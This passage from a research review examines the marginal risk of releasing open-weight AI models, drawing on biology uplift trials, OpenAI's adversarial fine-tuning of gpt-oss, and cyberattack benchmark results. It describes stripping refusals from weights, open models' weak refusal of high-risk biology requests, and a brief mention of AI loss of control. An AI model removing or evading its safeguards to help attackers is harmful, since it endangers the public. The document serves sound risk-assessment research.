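Supporters and critics of open weights both rely on claims about how much a release helps attackers, how well safeguards hold, how soon a similar model would have appeared anyway, and how much defenders gain. Estimating any of these requires comparing what happens if the developer publishes the weights with what happens if it does not. The difference in risk between these two scenarios is the marginal risk of the release.

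Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 ransomware attacks a year, and a release would raise that to 1,010. The absolute risk is then 1,010 attacks and the marginal risk is 10. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, write that marginal risk is generally easier to measure. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so nobody has good data on their total probability, but a tester can compare people who have a model with people who do not. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 percent more deaths from shark attacks.

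### Six steps, applied to the search for software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing marginal risk, which they adapted from computer security. One of their own examples is automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find flaws in other software. Their answers date from February 2024:

1. **Identify the threat.** Individual hackers, small groups or states could use a model to search programs for flaws that let them break in.
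2. **Describe the risk without open models.** Attackers already had automated tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected input until something breaks. They also had a natural advantage, since an attacker needs only one flaw and a defender has to deal with all of them.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Defenders can run the same tools first and repair what they find. Many companies pay outsiders to report flaws, and they layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything.
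4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with open models. A closed model's host can monitor its users, but looking for flaws is also ordinary security work, so the host may not be able to tell who is an attacker.
5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Defenders can use language models too, for example to make a fuzzer cover more of a program, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
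6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools, that they will invest in using them, and that better models will not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the marginal risk was low. Later readers can use the assumptions listed in the sixth step to judge when to stop relying on that conclusion. OpenAI's Greg Brockman warned in August 2026 that the next open release could help attackers considerably, which puts the last assumption in doubt. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about the risk from models of late 2026.

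Kapoor and colleagues applied the same steps to sexual images of real people made without their consent and reached the opposite conclusion, that the marginal risk was considerable. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them. But open image models let someone with no expertise make images of a specific person on a laptop or phone, and users can easily get around the safeguards. Victims had already come forward, and Kapoor and colleagues saw no good way to stop people from misusing models already in circulation. A general verdict on whether open models are dangerous would miss the difference between these two threats.

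Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. None of those six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk, though this did not make the studies wrong. The incomplete analysis also helps explain why researchers who disagreed were addressing different questions. One group could correctly show that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses, and another could correctly reply that the same information is on the web.

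### Who the attacker is

The first step includes naming the attacker, which developers often do vaguely. Zhang collected descriptions of attackers from twelve developers' safety policies. Magic, an American start-up, described one cyber attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published no such descriptions, although they have the least control over who uses their models.

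A model helps attackers most with what they lack. If one company tests with virologists and another with beginners, their results for marginal risk are therefore not comparable, even if both report on "biological misuse".

Zhang proposes an attacker profile with several levels for each attribute. Money runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. A small extremist cell might have little money and no laboratory but plenty of expertise and patience, and a label such as "low-resourced" would hide this. With the profile, companies would not have to agree on which attacker to worry about, but readers could see where they differ.

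### The choice of baseline

Even with the same attacker, the answer depends on what the tester compares the new model with. Suppose that 30 out of 100 beginners can complete some harmful task with a new open-weight model. The other numbers here are invented too:

| What the beginners would otherwise use | How many succeed with it | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 10 | 20 |
| Last year's best open-weight model | 26 | 4 |
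| A closed model with effective safeguards | 12 | 18 |
| A closed model with safeguards that are easy to get around | 29 | 1 |

All four answers in the last column are correct, but someone could use them to call the same release either dangerous or harmless. The two closed models show why Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed access is safe. Before using a closed model as the baseline, a tester has to find out how well its safeguards work.

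According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), studies of biological and cyber misuse typically compare a model with internet search. The paper suggests that comparing it with other available models could be more useful for judging a particular release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from baselines that include the riskiest models already available. Its review of company policies found that developers do not consistently say which kind of baseline they use.

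Using web search as the baseline measures how much AI has changed the danger overall. A comparison with older open models measures how much danger one more release adds, and a comparison with a guarded closed model measures how much the developer adds by publishing the weights instead of selling access. The developer's decision depends on the last two comparisons. Judging whether society is coping with AI requires the first.

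These comparisons describe a single moment. If another company is about to publish an equally capable model, withholding the weights only delays the harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* asks whether a company should take into account the models it expects from competitors, and warns that each company might then behave recklessly because it expects the others to. Even so, the timing of competitors' releases matters for predicting the effects of a release.

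### A simple model of net harm

The following formula puts these questions together for harm from attacks:

**Net harm = T × H × [(1 − s)u − d]**

| Term | Meaning | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| T | Months by which the release brings unguarded access forward | "How fast frontier capabilities reach open weights" |
| H | Harm per attack | "Harm already traced to released models" |
| u | Extra attacks per month if the released model had no safeguards | "How much models help with biological weapons" and "What open-weight models can do in cyberattack tests" |
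| s | Share of those attacks that the safeguards in the weights prevent | "Whether safeguards survive changes to the weights" |
| d | Attacks per month that defenders stop because they hold the weights | "What open weights give defenders and safety researchers" |

The part in square brackets is the net number of attacks the release adds each month. Attackers would carry out u extra attacks, the safeguards prevent some, and defenders use the same weights to stop d attacks. Multiplying by the harm per attack and the number of months gives the total net harm. A negative result means the release prevents more harm than it causes.

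Here are three cases with invented numbers. In each, H is 100 units of harm, u is 0.4 and d is 0.2:

| Case | T | s | Calculation | Net harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak safeguards | 5 | 0.1 | 5 × 100 × (0.36 − 0.2) | +80 |
| Stronger safeguards | 5 | 0.6 | 5 × 100 × (0.16 − 0.2) | −20 |
| Weak safeguards, slower diffusion | 10 | 0.1 | 10 × 100 × (0.36 − 0.2) | +160 |

Better safeguards turn a harmful release into a slightly beneficial one. With these numbers, the two effects balance when the safeguards prevent half of the extra attacks. Doubling T doubles the harm under the weaker safeguards and doubles the benefit, from −20 to −40, under the stronger ones. The speed of diffusion and H therefore determine the size of the effect, while u, s and d determine whether it is beneficial or harmful.

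This affects a common argument for release, that a capability will be public within months anyway. If that is true, T is small and the decision matters less, but the release could still be harmful. Supporters can also claim less benefit for defenders, who would have received an equally good model a few months later. If open models are far behind, as some critics think, T is large and the stakes are higher, but those critics still have to show that attackers would gain more than defenders.

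### Where the model fails

The formula works best for frequent attacks of moderate size and is misleading about rare catastrophes. One attack a month with a harm of 100 units has the same expected harm as a one-in-a-thousand monthly chance of an attack with a harm of 100,000. In the second case, five months would pass without an attack 99.5 percent of the time, so a quiet period after a release would be almost no evidence that the release was safe, and nobody could estimate u by counting past attacks. Many people would also refuse to accept a small chance of a pandemic in exchange for a steady reduction in ordinary cybercrime, even if the expected harm and benefit were equal.

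The formula also treats all **attackers** as one group. Suppose beginners would carry out 0.3 extra attacks a month and experts 0.1, and safeguards stop 90 percent of the beginners' attacks but none of the experts'. With T, H and d as in the first case, the net harm is −35. If one expert then removes the safeguards and publishes the modified weights, beginners can use those, and the net harm rises to +100. Tse and colleagues warn of this and distinguish four groups of attackers, from ordinary users to organisations with resources like a developer's.

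More detailed models avoid some of this. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk separately for different attackers and methods, such as phishing or ransomware against small companies, first without AI and then with it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate the starting risk from historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement. The extra detail helps only if someone can estimate the additional numbers. According to the second paper, there is no such starting point for loss of control, where an AI system itself acts against people's wishes.

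The formula also leaves out **benefits outside security**, such as cheaper software, scientific research and independence from large companies. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the six steps omit them too. A release with a net harm of +80 might therefore still be worthwhile, and one with −20 might be a bad idea for other reasons. Including these benefits would require measuring a hospital's privacy and a victim's losses in the same unit, which is partly a matter of values.

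Finally, T depends on what everyone else does. If ten companies are ready to publish similar models, each can truthfully say that its own release brings access forward by only a few days, even though access might come years later if all ten held back. The formula describes one company's choice correctly, but it can make it seem that no company is responsible for a harm they caused together.

### Whether small increases add up

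The main objection to marginal risk, raised by Tse and colleagues, is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 5 percent to the risk existing at the time. Ten releases that each add 5 percent would all pass, but together they would raise the risk by 63 percent, because each adds 5 percent to a total that already includes the earlier increases. If the regulator instead capped total risk at 20 percent above the original level, the fourth release would exceed the cap.

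The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-backed review of the science, calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. It says companies or regulators first need a stable limit on tolerable risk, so they can compare each increase with it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) repeat the warning in the next edition's chapter on open-weight models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* applies it to developers who compare a new open release with their previous one, and calls that practice "bad risk management policy".

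A blog post titled *marginal risk is bs* argues that a developer can pass any such test by releasing models in smaller steps. If a model would add too much risk in one release, the developer could release five intermediate versions, each of which adds an acceptable amount. A limit on the increase per year would prevent this, but the post's author has not seen anyone propose one.

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that the safety policies of at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic and OpenAI said they might relax their own safeguards if a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without equivalent protections. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the competitor. Without a promise like that, companies could lower their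 safeguards to match those of the least careful one.

Williams and colleagues also doubt that another dangerous model adds no risk when an equally dangerous one is already available. For misuse, this would be true only if attackers knew about the existing model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using the two together. The last condition is unlikely to hold because models have different strengths. For accidents, more users of unsafe models generally means more people harmed.

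Assigning responsibility is also a problem. Williams and colleagues imagine someone who has worked in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two would have caused their fatal disease. Each owner could say that the worker would have died anyway, so the mine's marginal contribution was zero. Some courts would still hold every owner liable. If several open models could each enable the same attack, their developers could make the same excuse.

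Defenders of marginal risk can reply that the risks of different models overlap. If ten models all help the same criminal with the same attack, there is only one attack, so adding up ten separate comparisons with web search would exaggerate the danger. *marginal risk is bs* concedes this in a footnote. But the 63 percent example already accounts for this overlap, because each 5 percent is what a release adds beyond all the earlier ones.

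A better reply is that defences improve between releases. If they reduced the total risk by 5 percent after each of the ten releases, the risk would end up about 2 percent below where it started. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* accepts that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. It is uncertain whether they will. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against AI risks, and many are at an early stage.

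The objection is therefore right that marginal risk cannot by itself determine how much danger is acceptable. Someone has to set a limit on total risk and check it regularly. But a developer or government needs to estimate marginal risk to predict what a particular decision will change. When an equally capable model is already on thousands of hard drives, withholding another may reduce risk very little, however high the total is. In that case, the useful response is to improve defences or agree on limits that bind several developers.

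Tse and colleagues try to combine both approaches. They want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold for release. They would also base the amount of testing on a model's distance from the closed frontier, testing open models most thoroughly when they exceed it and only lightly when they are well below it. The second rule has the moving baseline that critics object to. As closed models improve, models more capable than any that exist today will eventually be well below the frontier, and they would get only the lightest checks unless the periodic review tightens the rule.

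## How much models help with biological weapons

Uplift is how much better a person can do a task with a model than with a stated alternative, such as web search. An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people, so even modest uplift in biology would weigh heavily against releasing a model's weights. Since 2024, researchers have tried to measure uplift by giving some people a model and others only the internet, then comparing how well each group does.

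### From knowledge to a working weapon

An attacker with an idea still has to acquire a dangerous organism, grow enough of it, put it into a usable form and release it. Failure at any stage can end the attempt. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) uses these stages to organise some of its test questions. Some of the work is reading and planning, where a language model can help directly. Much of the rest is laboratory work, which depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire by practice. A beginner can follow written instructions for keeping cells alive in a dish and still not notice that the cells look unhealthy.

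Suppose a novice has a 25 percent chance of producing a correct plan and a 1 percent chance of carrying out a correct plan in the laboratory. The chance of doing both is 1 in 400. A model that made every plan correct would raise it to 1 in 100. One side could truthfully say the model had quadrupled the danger, while the other could point out that 99 out of 100 novices would still fail. The model could raise the chance further only by helping with the laboratory work, so the dispute is largely about whether models can do that.

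Some biologists think people rely too much on this barrier. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers weak protection. Jia, Bostock and Mak wrote it for SecureBio, a non-profit that also develops many of the tests in this field.

### The first trials

RAND published an early trial in January 2024. Small teams spent up to seven weeks planning a biological attack in a fictional scenario, some with a language model and the internet, others with the internet alone. Experts scored the plans, and there was no statistically significant difference between the two groups' scores.

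OpenAI reported its own trial the same month, with 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students who had taken at least one university biology course. People who could use GPT-4 and the internet gave more accurate answers than those who had only the internet, by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant.

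Companies found more uplift as their models improved. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon. They also criticize earlier studies for often having only 8 to 10 participants. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

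### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, ran a larger trial with 57 novices and eight sets of biology tasks. Ten participants had no science background and alternated between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and most did one longer task under one of the two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models could use several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

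Novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent without models to just over 17 percent with them, a little more than threefold. The headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, novices scored 10 percent without models and 41 percent with them, while experts without models scored 31 percent. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. About 90 percent of the novices with models gave no sign that the models' safeguards had caused them difficulty.

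On many tasks the models scored higher alone than novices did when using them, so the novices were not getting the best available answers. Models gave no advantage on one task, a long virology exercise in which people with only the internet scored 58 percent and people with models scored 53 percent. The organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search for it. If so, part of the uplift on other tasks came from models helping people find the right source, which a patient attacker might manage without a model.

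The UK government's AI Security Institute found a similar effect on written plans. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times higher odds of writing feasible step-by-step laboratory instructions for recovering a virus than people who used only the internet. The institute graded the instructions on a ten-point scale and had some carried out in a laboratory to check that the grades were realistic.

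### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. According to METR (2026), it was still unclear at the time whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much LLMs help novices with laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, the research organisation Active Site gave them an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Five tasks together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Nobody taught the participants any methods, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included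 irrelevant ones.

The study randomly assigned 77 people to use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people with models completed the three core tasks, and so did five people without. This was the result that Hong and colleagues had chosen in advance as the main one, and it shows no benefit. Some of the other results favoured the models:

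- In cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing, 69 percent succeeded with models and 55 percent without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions.
- People with models finished the cell culture task about six days sooner.
- When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them.
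- Pooling all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made people less successful, to 2.62.

The trial was too small to reliably detect a modest effect. Its planners expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group to complete the core tasks, but only about 6 percent of all participants did. With so few successes, the trial had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices five times as successful at this work, but much weaker evidence that the models made no difference.

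### Why written tests show more uplift

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review comparing the two trials, suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. The obvious explanation is that participants lacked manual skill, and some evidence supports this. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, or any other resource, perhaps because videos show what a technique should look like.

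However, the pattern of failures does not fit this explanation well. Experts had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. They did much worse at assembling DNA, which is hard largely because of the need to choose the right pieces and reagents, and the models often suggested the wrong ones. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without them, but were about as likely to ask for the correct ones.

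*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' conversations with the models and finds that incorrect advice was frequent. It concludes that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. This matters for forecasting because developers can correct wrong advice by training a better model, whereas a lack of manual skill may be harder for a chatbot to remedy.

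A novice may also not know what to ask a model, or may not recognise a wrong answer. Written tests leave out both difficulties, partly because experts write the questions in precise technical language. Hong and colleagues think these difficulties could explain part of the gap. They also point out that 40 percent of the people with models never uploaded a photograph of their work.

Finally, a test with separate questions gives credit for each correct answer, while a laboratory procedure can fail because of one mistake. Someone with a 90 percent chance of getting each step right will complete a procedure of ten independent steps only about 35 percent of the time. A model can therefore help people with many steps without greatly increasing the number who finish, which is roughly what happened in Active Site's laboratory.

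### Whether newer models have changed the result

Rodriguez and colleagues found that advice had become more accurate by 2026. A 2026 model recommended the correct DNA fragments and the correct method for joining them, both of which a mid-2025 model had got wrong. This removes one of the causes of failure in the 2025 trial. However, they assessed only the quality of the advice, and only a new laboratory trial could show how many more novices would succeed with it.

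In AISI's internal studies, novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. The report gives no success rate for people without a model, so the novices' success does not show how much the model helped. The link between use and success could mean that using the model helped, or that more motivated people both used it more and worked harder. Hong and colleagues looked for the same link in cell culture and did not find one.

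The best controlled laboratory evidence, from 2025, shows modest uplift at most. Treating that result as a lasting limit would be unwise, because the models tested are more than a year old and at least one known reason for their failure has become weaker. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version of it for misuse, as an attacker might. Wallace and colleagues assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but lacked the means to build such a model from scratch.

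The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which worked almost completely. They then trained it on biology, including laboratory protocols into which they had inserted errors. The modified model scored above the expert reference level on long written questions about biological threats, but it remained below the experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

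The modified model scored about one point higher than OpenAI's closed o3 on a test of tacit knowledge and worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was generally more capable than the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but often only slightly. SecureBio ran four more tests and found that the modified model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 percentage points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

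Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" without substantially advancing what open models could do. They did not give the competing models the same training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and overstated gpt-oss's lead. This makes their conclusion that the added risk was small more convincing.

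The cybersecurity tests showed less improvement. OpenAI trained the model on 264 hacking exercises and then tested it on harder ones written for professionals. Its score rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, every model failed every time unless the testers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve 75 percent of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would risk discovery on a live system.

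Removing refusals made no difference to these scores because the original model had never refused the exercises. Web access rarely helped either. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. The cyber result is a poor guide to later models because developers work hard to improve these general skills for commercial reasons.

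Critics have focused on how to interpret the study. Transformer objected to the moving baseline, and Wallace and colleagues had themselves written that developers should also consider absolute risk. Zhang, who proposed the attacker profiles, emphasises that gpt-oss came close to closed models and experts. On the test of tacit knowledge, the best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance.

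OpenAI tested what the modified model could answer but did not give it to novices, so the study ranks gpt-oss among other models without measuring how much it would help a person. The study may also have underestimated what the model could do, because it used fairly little training data and simple tools. The findings support only the claim that releasing gpt-oss added little to what people could already download in August 2025, not that an open model of that level was harmless. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually cross OpenAI's danger threshold.

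### From closed models to open ones

The OpenAI trial of 2024, Anthropic's trials and the laboratory trial all used closed models, and the computer trial relied mainly on them. These trials' results apply to an open-weight model only if three conditions hold.

First, the open model must be at least as capable at the task. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first open-weight model, compares Beam with 12 other open models on tests by SecureBio. Some of its results, in percent:

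| Test | Expert reference | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 33 | 48.5 | 59.3 |
| Advanced research problems | 14 | 37.9 | 47.9 |
| Virology troubleshooting, text only | 21.1 | 52 | 50.5 |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31 | 61 | 60 |

All 13 open models scored at least 48 percent on the pathogen test. The models in the 2025 computer trial averaged 41 percent without human help, on an earlier version of the test. By this measure, open models now outperform the closed models that greatly improved novices' results on written tasks.

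They also do well on some practical tasks done on a computer. Three of the open models succeeded in every attempt at designing DNA fragments that a laboratory could join together. On a harder task, disguising a sequence from the screening tools that DNA suppliers use, Kimi K3 had the highest average score, at 46 percent. Both tasks were simulations with ten sequences each, and nobody ordered or assembled any DNA.

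The second condition is that safeguards do not stop models from giving this help. The laboratory trial resembled open-weight use because the companies had switched off their safety classifiers for it. In November 2026, users hardly needed to modify many open models to get past their safeguards. Reflection AI sent 13 models 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77 percent, Beam 65 percent and gpt-oss 61 percent. The other ten refused 36 percent or fewer. Some developers also remove biology texts from the training data, which may be harder for a downloader to reverse than a refusal.

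The third condition is that people can use the open model under similar circumstances. In a laboratory, this includes showing it photographs, searching the web and asking follow-up questions for weeks. Reflection AI's virology test left out the 172 questions that require images, so its scores are weak evidence of whether open models can recognise contamination in a photograph of a dish. Some attackers may also find the largest models hard to run privately, though hosting companies offer many of them.

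For planning and other computer work, the first two conditions now appear to hold, and the uplift that Zhang and colleagues measured probably applies to open models too. The laboratory result applies less well. If mid-2025 closed models gave novices little help in the laboratory, similarly capable open models would probably give little too. But the open models of late 2026 are more capable than those closed models were, so the trial does not rule out that they would help more.

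Reflection AI also ran a small trial in which twenty participants with no scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus in a laboratory. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. A specialist scored the plans, which nobody carried out. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's total.

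From this, Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices, and it used the trial as one reason to rate Beam's biological risk as "Limited". The trial is too weak to support the conclusion about uplift. No group worked with only the internet, so the trial could not measure uplift from either model. Even if one novice in ten could write a good plan with Beam, a group of ten would include no such person about 35 percent of the time. Beam's lower score may also partly reflect its training to refuse, which someone with the weights can try to undo.

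The rating depends more on a comparison with other open models, for which the evidence is better. Beam scored in the middle of the group or lower on most of the capability tests, so its release probably gave little extra help to an attacker who could already download Kimi K3. The comparison doesn't measure how much danger Kimi K3 had added four months earlier.

### The trial that would settle the question

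A decisive trial would repeat Active Site's experiment with a current open model and compare four groups of novices:

- people with only the internet
- people with the best open model already available
- people with the new open model, after experts had removed its refusals and trained it further on biology
- people with a leading closed model whose safeguards were working

Participants in all four groups would work with a harmless virus but complete the whole process, including obtaining the materials and setting up the laboratory, which the 2025 trial left out. They would need enough practice with the models to use them well, and should be allowed to upload photographs. A parallel trial with trained biologists would also be worthwhile, because they can recognise bad advice and may therefore gain more from good advice.

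The number of people a trial needs depends on how much uplift would matter. If 6.6 percent of people succeed with only the internet, as in Active Site's 2025 trial, each group would need more than 300 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling. Around 40 per group would be enough to detect a fivefold increase. A trial with four groups of that size would need 160 people, about as many as Active Site recruited. Detecting a difference between two similar open models would take far more people.

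A fivefold increase is a useful threshold because forecasters have already associated it with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The same forecasters had overestimated how many novices would succeed in the 2025 trial, so their estimate is only a rough guide. If the new model produced a fivefold increase over both the internet and older open models, it would be hard to call its marginal risk small. If it did no better than the older models, withholding it would do little to prevent a biological attack, even if both helped much more than the internet did.

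## What open-weight models can do in cyberattack tests

In most of the cyber tests of 2026, testers gave a model a target, let it work alone for hours and then checked whether it had broken in. They could do this because a cyberattack takes place on computers, whereas a biological attack requires laboratory work, which a chatbot can only advise on. The cyber scores therefore measure what a model can do by itself, while the biology trials measured how much models helped people.

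### What the tests measure

Some tests measure whether a model can find vulnerabilities, the software flaws that let attackers break in. One of them, CyberGym, has 1,507 tasks. Baptista and Chen of Reuters write that a model must review code, identify a security flaw and confirm that it is real. Confirmation matters because most of what an automated search finds is useless to an attacker. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a commentary on these benchmarks, the researchers who introduced CyberGym got 759 crashes from one search, and manual checking confirmed nine new flaws.

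An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make the program do something it shouldn't. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The test runs whatever the model submits and records how far it gets. The first milestones are reaching the faulty code and making it crash. The last is arbitrary code execution, meaning the attacker can run any code on the target. Models get credit for partial progress, so a score of 50 percent could mean complete exploits for half the flaws or half-finished exploits for all of them.

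Other tests simulate a whole network, and the model has to move from one machine to the next until it reaches a goal. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A model that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time would complete all 32 only about one time in five, unless it can notice its mistakes and recover.

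### Kimi K3 in July

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US government counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. They reported on 23 July that the model performed significantly worse than the best closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, while the top US models averaged 76.2 percent. All of Kimi K3's score came from partial progress. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution for any of the 41 flaws, while the best models achieved it for an average of 20.

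On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. It did complete the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven out of ten.

The average is a poor guide to what an attacker could do, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, ten independent attempts would give about a 65 percent chance of at least one success. But that rate is estimated from only ten test attempts, so it could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to over 40 percent.

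The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. They also noted that the simulation was easier than a real attack because it had no active defenders or defensive software, did not penalise actions that would set off an alarm, and included a path built for the attacker to find. On a real network, nine failed attempts might well alert someone before the attacker could try a tenth time.

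For many attackers, the practical gap between Kimi K3 and the closed models was smaller than the gap in these scores. The institutes switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. In July, a criminal might therefore have got more help from Kimi K3 than from a more capable closed model.

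UK AISI and CAISI called their Kimi K3 results preliminary. The way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability relied on ExploitBench alone.

### GLM-5.3 in August

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 three weeks later, on 14 August, and published the weights on 25 August after a short delay for safety testing. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives these scores. ExploitGym is another test of exploit building, with 869 tasks:

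| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, finding flaws (percent) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench, building exploits (percent) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 32.2 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 2 hours | 29 | 105 | 36 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 6 hours | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 scored highest on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, but the five models' scores are so close that the test hardly separates them any more. On exploits, GLM-5.3 was far ahead of the other open models but well behind the two closed ones.

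The ExploitGym figures partly reflect speed. Z.ai calculated each model's time from the rate at which it typically produces tokens (words and word fragments). At 115 tokens a second, GLM-5.3 could write about 830,000 in two hours. Kimi K3, at 40 a second, could write about 290,000 in that time and would need about six hours to match GLM-5.3's output. GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours, while Kimi K3 completed 36 in two hours and 70 in six. The larger gap, at two hours, would matter more to an attacker who is short of time.

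Z.ai describes the hacking ability as "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai had also deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. Both accounts can be true if the company meant to improve the model's ability to find vulnerabilities and the model also became much better at building exploits.

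### Whether outside testers agreed

A developer that reports its own scores could choose flattering conditions. In this case, two governments repeated ExploitBench and got similar results. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, and Japan's AI Safety Institute published one on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, compares the scores on the test's 16-point scale:

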